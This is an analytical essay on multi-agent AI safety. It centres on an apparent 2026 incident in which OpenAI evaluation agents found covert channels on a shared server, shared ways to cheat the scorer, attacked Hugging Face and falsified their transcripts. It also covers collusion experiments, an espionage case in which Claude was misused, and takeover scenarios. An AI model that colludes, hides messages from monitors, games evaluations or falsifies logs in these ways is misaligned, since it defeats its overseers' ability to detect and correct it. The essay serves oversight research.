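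All nine benchmarks run in sandboxes, artificial environments cut off from real systems, and give the agents a restricted set of tools. Six measure safety but not whether the agents can do useful work. A group of agents can do well on such a test because it is incompetent, and its score may then worsen as the models improve. None of the benchmarks tests how failures spread from one agent to the next, or what agents coordinate to do over long periods in real use. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026.

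The agents on OpenAI's message board had real tools, could work for days and found a way to communicate that nobody had given them. A developer could have run all nine benchmarks, including *Colosseum*, without testing for that combination.

Safety results do not carry over reliably even from one single-agent test to another. The analysis of the 40 benchmarks included a trial of 12 models on four of them, none of which was mainly about groups. The researchers used Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the four safety rankings agreed. The result was 0.10, no better than chance. For example, GPT-5.4 was among the safest models when users asked for something harmful, with an unsafe score of 4%, but it followed hidden malicious instructions every time on another benchmark. Grok 4.20 scored 74% on the first test and 40% on the second.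 Developers therefore have even less reason to expect single-agent tests to predict how agents behave together.

### Funding and official guidance

By 2026 at least one large funder, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, was asking for this kind of work. Its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), has three broad aims. The third covers both the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors and the risks from interacting agents.

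Under that aim, Schmidt Sciences asks when agents learn to coordinate in ways that defeat oversight, and when they together gain a dangerous ability that no single agent has. It wants tests that can detect collusion in realistic, high-stakes settings and methods that reliably prevent it. It also asks how interaction strengthens or weakens the faults of individual agents, which is the question Anderson's account of the OpenAI agents left open. The agenda cites Hammond and colleagues and *Distributional AGI Safety*, so the 2025 lists had reached people who decide which research to fund. The agenda invites proposals but does not show how much money followed.

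O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas in 2025, an average of just under $2 million each. The $10 million that their survey asked people to imagine would have been a large investment in any one of those areas. Open Philanthropy also had unusual influence over what researchers studied. Researchers credited it in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers in the conference data, compared with 10 for the next most credited philanthropic funder.

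Governments can also fund research that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three approaches: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and deliberately building small misaligned models to study. Companies had published only two papers on safety by design, but the UK government's research agency ARIA had committed £59 million to one branch of it, the search for systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

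Official guidance on interacting agents was appearing by mid-2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were among the lead writers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who took part as individuals. The contributors met on 18 and 19 May, less than a week after OpenAI's agents had started leaving notes for one another. The report came out in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face.

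Several of Casper and Mindermann's recommendations concern interacting agents. For agents used in business, they list multi-agent red-teaming, in which testers try to make several agents fail together, and ways to identify agents so that others can trace their actions. To counter cyberattacks, they recommend monitoring groups of deployed agents to detect and stop coordinated misuse. The monitoring is meant to catch people who direct many agents against a target. It could also catch agents that organise themselves, but only if it covers the places where developers test agents as well as those where customers use them.

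The subject is less prominent in the report's summary of what had become critical over the previous year. The summary's three headings are growing misuse, models that anyone can download and alter, and systems that resist or undermine oversight. None refers to interaction between agents, although the last could include agents that cooperate to evade a monitor.

The companion report on managing agents gives the subject more weight by making multi-agent stability one of its ten principles. But Casper and Mindermann say the evidence and tools behind these principles vary in maturity. Some principles are fairly easy to put into practice with existing tools, while practices for multi-agent systems are among those still being researched.

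None of this is binding. Casper and Mindermann describe the consensus as a scientific document rather than a policy, and say that ways of governing agents are "only just beginning to emerge". The companion report sets out the policy background to each principle in places such as the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. It also finds that model developers, businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for managing agents, and that none of them can make agents safe alone.

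### Why companies had little reason to do more

Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial reasons for a company to pay for safety research: it may protect the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Companies have good commercial reasons to pay for research on human feedback, because it makes a chatbot less likely to offend people, which prevents embarrassing stories, and more likely to answer helpfully, which attracts customers. This research was also the largest group of papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

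Companies have less to gain in reputation from work on multi-agent safety than from making their own systems safe, because it may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems cause harm by interacting. People can usually trace harm caused by a single system to its developer. Unclear responsibility also makes effective rules harder to write, which reduces the pressure that regulation might otherwise put on companies.

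This explanation fits Moltbook better than the message boards at OpenAI. Moltbook involved many owners and developers, but OpenAI alone was responsible for the agents on its server, so doubt about who would take the blame cannot explain why it did not follow the agents' reasoning during those evaluations. A company that runs many of its own agents has much the same reason to supervise the group as to supervise each agent.

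Companies have a commercial reason to study how agents interact, but mostly to make them work together better. Customers will pay for agents that divide up a task and combine the results, but are less likely to notice a safeguard that stops agents from sharing a way to cheat. Training that makes agents more useful can also make them less safe. OpenAI believes that training its models to use subagents also encouraged its agents to cooperate without permission. Commercial interest in multi-agent systems can therefore grow while research on their safety falls further behind.

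Testing systems from several companies together is also difficult because competitors would have to cooperate. They may worry about breaking competition law or revealing trade secrets, and joint work takes time to organise. Delaney and colleagues think these obstacles could be overcome. Governments often allow competitors to cooperate for the public good, for example on technical standards. Several leading AI companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up to help them cooperate on safety.

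The companies have since done more than Delaney and colleagues expected in 2024. *Distributional AGI Safety* would probably have counted as multi-agent safety research under the 2024 method, as would Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematical agents and Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents, if they met the method's rules on where a paper appeared and who wrote it. The growing use of agents gave both companies a practical reason to study groups of them, even though the problem of shared blame remained.

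More research alone would not have changed what developers did. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt them. A regulator or customer could ask a developer to show that it looks for unapproved communication among the agents it runs, and that someone has the authority to stop those agents. They could require this before anyone settles the harder question of who is responsible when different companies' agents interact.

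## Whether the incidents of 2026 had been foreseen

People who largely agreed on the facts of the attack on Hugging Face disagreed about what it implied about earlier research. Some thought AI safety researchers had underrated the danger from groups of agents. Others thought researchers had foreseen the danger but developers had failed to act. Two other explanations put less weight on groups. One is that the trouble came from a single model's habit of cheating, repeated in every copy. The other is that OpenAI made ordinary mistakes in isolating and monitoring its agents.

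### An investigator's surprise

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the attack, wrote afterwards in a personal capacity that she had at first fundamentally misunderstood what happened. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, or that one agent had started several subagents, but found about 1,200 separate agents working together. When she read that agents were "leaving notes", she suspected this was a garbled reference to the summaries an agent writes for itself when its working memory fills up. In fact, the agents had several message boards and also communicated in at least two places on the open internet.

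Her other three mistakes concerned the agents' behaviour. She thought they had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their tasks, when most of them were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. She did not expect agents to risk their own tasks to help their peers. And she had never before seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up what they had done.

Cotra was wrong about the facts of one incident when OpenAI had published little about it, and she does not claim that nobody had imagined such an incident. Her account is better evidence of what researchers expected than of what they had written. She works on the misbehaviour of AI agents, yet she did not at first consider a large unplanned network as an explanation. Other informed observers understood the incident similarly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July, described a single unreleased AI that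 tried to cheat on a test.

The complaint of neglect also predates the attack. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, called the Cooperative AI Foundation's survey "rather terrifying" and probably the most comprehensive so far. The essay said that the danger from groups of agents had nonetheless "so far flown under the radar", and that a web search for the risks of AI agents mostly turned up advice to organisations on defending themselves.

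### "None of this was unanticipated"

Anderson, by contrast, wrote, "None of this was unanticipated", and pointed to the warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had warned of rogue swarms, agents that jointly manipulate people, and attacks split into harmless-looking pieces.

Developers also had a real case to learn from by November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into innocent-looking tasks, then gave these to other Claude agents. This got round both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. The case showed that checking each agent's work separately could fail, though it was not a precedent for agents that organise themselves, because humans directed the whole operation.

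Anderson has an interest in the claim because his employer published the survey, but anyone can check it against the texts. It holds for broad kinds of danger but less well for the details. For example, a warning about rogue swarms would not have led a security team to look for messages in the directory names of a software server.

Some evidence also suggests that people inside OpenAI recognised a pattern but could not pursue it. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) reports that some of the company's investigators wanted to look more closely at the wider activity that the German wiki was part of. Others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted, according to four people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident and said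 the activity on the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face.

### One model's fault in many copies

One argument for blaming a single model is that most of the agents' actions were familiar. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, these included escapes from test environments, fabricated results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done. On this view, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies of a model that cheats when it is stuck, and only copies already trying to cheat were likely to find the board.

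If reward hacking led agents to the board, the field's priorities were largely right, because researchers were already studying it and where it leads. An Anthropic study found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute then looked for the same effect in their own training runs and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, from a third group, describes a model that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways to do so, but did not become more broadly misaligned.

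Astral Codex Ten's July account fits this reading, although it was written before the scale of the cooperation was public. The later findings make it harder to defend. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said in interviews quoted in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message one another and encouraging them to achieve objectives together. The agents had therefore learned both to cheat and to cooperate before the test. A model that had learned only to cheat might have read other agents' notes for its own benefit, but it would have had little reason to give up its own chances to help them.

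A defender could answer that cooperativeness is also a property of one model, which a developer could test by giving a single agent a fake message board. This test would be useful and require few resources. Anderson accepts that tests of one agent might in theory bring out the same behaviour, but argues that they cannot predict how a larger group would develop or what it could do.

### An ordinary engineering failure

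In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Vivek Haldar calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. A model can affect the world only through its harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. OpenAI had made this harness permissive to measure the model's full ability. Haldar considers it standard practice to monitor network traffic in and out of the test environments, and he asks why nobody did. He also objects that the agents could tamper with the record of their own actions. In ordinary security work, whoever is under audit must not control the audit log, so he wants a log kept outside the agents' control that they can add to but never rewrite.

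OpenAI partly had such a log. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could edit files inside their own test environments but correctly concluded that the real record was elsewhere. However, some agents created false entries by replacing part of the software that executed their commands, so their transcripts showed one command while a different one ran. A log that nobody can rewrite would still have contained these entries, because they were false when they were recorded. Detecting them requires a second record that does not depend on the agent's machine, such as one of network traffic. Haldar recommends this kind of independent recording.

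Isolating the agents was also harder than it sounds. The agents on OpenAI's server wrote messages in directory names, in the "property" fields attached to stored files, and in the invented names of pages they requested, which the server then saved. Blocking one of these channels would have left the others open. A developer could give every agent a separate server, or one it can only read from, but must then check that no agent's requests leave traces that other agents can see.

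Haldar explains well why nobody stopped the agents but says less about why they behaved as they did. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES and now runs a non-profit that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares running the test without safeguards to taking the handcuffs off a group of prisoners to see what they do. Stronger safeguards would have prevented the attack, but the developer still learned something worrying about the agents.

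### Five features of the attack

The four explanations can be compared against specific features of the agents' behavior. For each feature, the table shows whether earlier writers described it, whether researchers tested it and whether OpenAI's safeguards covered it.

| Feature | Had anyone described it? | Had anyone tested it? | Did safeguards cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copies find one another | Partly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues imagined agents plotting on a shared board, but those agents already had the board | Apparently not. *Colosseum* gave its agents a ready-made secret channel | OpenAI relied on isolation, but the agents shared a server |
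| Agents share ways to cheat | Yes. Akbir described agents copying one another's shortcuts | Partly. Lee and Tiwari tested the spread of instructions planted by an attacker | No. Nobody was following the agents' reasoning |
| Agents divide up the work | Yes. Hammond and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues both described it | Yes, but in teams that researchers had set up | No. According to Anderson, monitors check each agent separately |
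| Agents risk their own tasks for the group | Barely. Bostrom discussed copies with shared goals that act almost as one organism | Apparently not | No |
| Agents join in because others do | Yes. Akbir described standards slipping through bad examples | Partly. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the spread of misaligned ideas easy to limit | No |

Earlier writers had the least to say about how isolated agents would find each other. According to Wijk and colleagues, the clue that led agents to each other was that the server had stored files fetched by other users. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had started a smaller one about five hours earlier, using a different feature of the server. Two groups had therefore independently found a way to communicate on the same day, so the discovery was not a fluke. A developer could have tested for this before July by leaving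 a note on the server and seeing whether an agent replied.

Agents used the board mostly to share methods. Leaving aside files, they sent about 37,000 messages offering information or ideas between 7 and 13 July, and about 3,800 that Wijk and colleagues classed as coordination. Google DeepMind published the closest laboratory test in September, too late to serve as a warning. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how cheating spread in that experiment. The agents, all copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted their proofs to a simple checking program, and one found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem so that a hard statement became trivial to prove. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents could read how the trick worked, so the cheat could spread even if the agent that found it told no others.

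Researchers had better grounds for expecting a division of labour. Professor Baronchelli's earlier work had shown that AI agents can develop shared conventions without central control. In January 2026 he called for governance to "move beyond single-model safety", as quoted by City St George's. He was concerned with swarms that fake public opinion on social media, but the OpenAI agents also developed conventions.

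Agents in the attack were clearly influenced by their peers' example, though it is difficult to say how much. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Some agents cited their peers as a justification. But the confirmation also showed that the method worked, and an agent could have joined for that reason alone, even if it didn't care what its peers thought.

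Earlier writing contained the fewest precedents for agents giving up their own chances for the group, which supports Cotra. Yet OpenAI could have stopped this behaviour without predicting it. A monitor that detected agents writing to the server, with someone ready to act on the alert, would have interrupted all five. This supports Haldar on what OpenAI should have done first. Research on groups is still necessary, because an alert helps only if the people who receive it understand how serious it is, and tests could have shown what such boards can lead to. Anderson found hardly any tests of groups in system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model before release.

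### One agent or many?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. If those copies count as one agent, the blame falls on a single faulty system that ran many times, but if they count as many, OpenAI had a network to manage. Krueger suggested to CBS News that a swarm, like a colony of bees, "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* leaves open whether economics, sociology or the study of collective intelligence will best explain such groups, but argues that it matters that the agents called themselves a swarm, because a model's idea of what it is can affect what it does.

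Copies of a model do not always behave alike. In Google DeepMind's experiment, all the agents ran on one model and had the same instructions not to cheat, yet some cheated and others reported them. The OpenAI agents vetoed one another's plans and had different information and computing budgets. But they trusted strangers without needing persuasion and reached similar conclusions from similar evidence.

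A study by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang shows how the same misconduct can arise with or without communication. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes the set-up. Pairs of agents completed ten tasks, such as testing code or querying a database, and judged each other's work over a chat. Each pair earned a shared bonus for correct verdicts. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. An agent that obeyed the rules therefore had to reject good work and lose the bonus.

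Collusion appeared in 94% of the sequences, across ten models, but the models reached it differently. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to break the rule in 90% of trials. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common pattern (62.5%) was for one agent to break the rule and the other to follow once it saw the reward. In 68% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, each agent decided to ignore the rule without discussing it with the other. Testing a single agent might well have revealed this last tendency, but it could not have shown agents negotiating. The 94% figure is less alarming than it sounds because agents solved 85% to 94% of the tasks correctly, so most of the work they approved was good.

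A simple calculation shows why communication matters even among identical models. Suppose 1,200 copies each have a 1 in 1,200 chance of discovering a certain way into a company's servers. If they can't communicate, one copy on average will have the method. If they share everything, all of them will have it as soon as any one succeeds, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − 1/1,200)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

On average, about 760 agents then have the method. Making each copy ten times less likely to discover it lowers the average to about 114, while preventing the copies from sharing it lowers the average to one. Better training could reduce the number further than this calculation shows if it also made agents refuse to use methods that others had found.

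These figures are for copies that make discoveries independently. If the copies behaved identically, either all or none would find the method, and sharing would add nothing. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the independent case, because hundreds of agents used what one had discovered.

Treating copies of a model as one agent is therefore reasonable when looking for the origin of a fault, since correcting the model corrects every copy, but it is misleading when estimating how much harm the fault can do. Research on reward hacking in single models remains worthwhile in both cases, but developers have no good reason to postpone work on groups until that research is finished.

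Anderson also warns that because copies of a model are similar, many could start misbehaving at once for a local reason. A harmful idea might pass from agent to agent, or all of them might encounter the same misleading text in a codebase or on a popular website. This could happen even without the secret, consistent bad goal that researchers have often worried about. Developers may argue that a system is safe because current models show no sign of such a goal, but that would not rule out this kind of failure. Anderson considers it less dangerous than a deliberate conspiracy among agents, but thinks developers underestimate it. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor too.

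### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

The OpenAI agents' goal was to pass a test. Anderson, who builds on a post by Hu and Mallen about how swarms might lead to an AI takeover, argues that later groups will tend to have more ambitious goals, and gives three reasons.

1. Formation. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, skill and access than one agent has, so an agent with such a goal has more reason to recruit others. As models improve, agents with modest goals will get stuck less often and will seldom need help.
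2. Drift. If agents in a group occasionally acquire new goals, those with ambitious ones will try hardest to influence the rest.
3. Selection. When developers shut groups down, the most covert and persistent ones survive.

A hypothetical example illustrates the limits of the argument from formation. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has an ambitious goal and a 50% chance of seeking partners, while an ordinary agent has a 5% chance. Ambitious agents then make up about 1% of those that seek partners, ten times their share of all agents. If better models reduce the chance for ordinary agents to 0.5%, the share rises to about 9%. Groups become more ambitious than the population they come from, as Anderson predicts, but ordinary agents still outnumber ambitious ones by about ten to one. The outcome depends on whether a few ambitious agents can win over the rest, and Anderson acknowledges that nobody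 knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones.

The 2026 attack provides little evidence of drift in the group's goals. Its methods escalated from asking for ideas to breaking into another company, but the aim remained to cheat on the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues report that the main coordinator hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs that the agents had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. A group that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to stay in those systems. But four days on one board is a short time for goals to change, so this is only modest evidence against the prediction.

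The argument from selection has a gap, because a group can be persistent without being ambitious. After OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, for example, the agents set up new boards and went back to cheating. Anderson also suggests that accounts of the attack will enter the training data of future models and may teach those models to form swarms, though he does not expect this effect to be large.

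The essayist baronca, in *AI*, sees no evidence that the agents adopted a goal opposed to the one humans had given them, and describes what happened as "coordination" rather than an awakening. baronca is right that there was no grand plan, but is too generous to the agents. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and they knew they were breaking that rule.

Cotra used "ambition" more broadly, to include the size of a project as well as its final purpose. Publicly known reward hacks from six months earlier typically involved one agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from those hacks to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge or control. They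 could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security, while the company handed more of its work to them. If governments and armies also came to depend on these systems, the agents might be able to seize power.

Only the prediction about a rogue deployment has a date, early 2027. Cotra presents the later steps as plausible rather than likely, and each depends on people failing to notice or respond. "More than halfway" is her judgement, since there is no scale for measuring it. But her argument doesn't require agents to want power from the start, because agents that only wanted to keep cheating would also benefit from disabling the systems that might catch them.

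### Are colluding groups the greater threat?

Maurice Chiodo, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, read some of the messages from the German wiki and thought they resembled the work of an underground network. He told Seetharaman and Satter that the greatest threat from advanced AI may come from "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than a single superintelligent system. The wiki is a good example of his point because the agents there were looking up facts. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, made the related point that rogue behaviour may not be limited to hacking tests, where people had often dismissed it as a by-product of the task.

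Google DeepMind's experiment suggests that groups of agents can also resist misconduct. According to The Indian Express, the agents that opposed cheating organised boycotts, filed formal complaints and proposed fixes to the checking system. The researchers suggested supporting such efforts with rules that agents choose collectively and penalties that increase with each offence.

Unlike the OpenAI agents, the agents in that experiment had a reason to object to cheating. They were competing for a limited supply of unsolved problems, and opposition appeared as cheating used up that supply. At OpenAI, an agent that fooled the scorer would have taken nothing from the others and might have helped them all. If this explains the difference in behavior, developers cannot rely on agents to report one another when they all gain from the same cheat.

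The term "semi-intelligent" also probably does not fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since most of them ran on an advanced research model. Understanding AI describes swarms as another way to turn computing power into better results, at least up to a point, and reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents in September to solve a famous mathematical problem within days. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to build large groups out of their most capable models. Chiodo's warning is still a good reason to study groups now, but developers may not face the choice he presents between one very intelligent system and many weaker ones.
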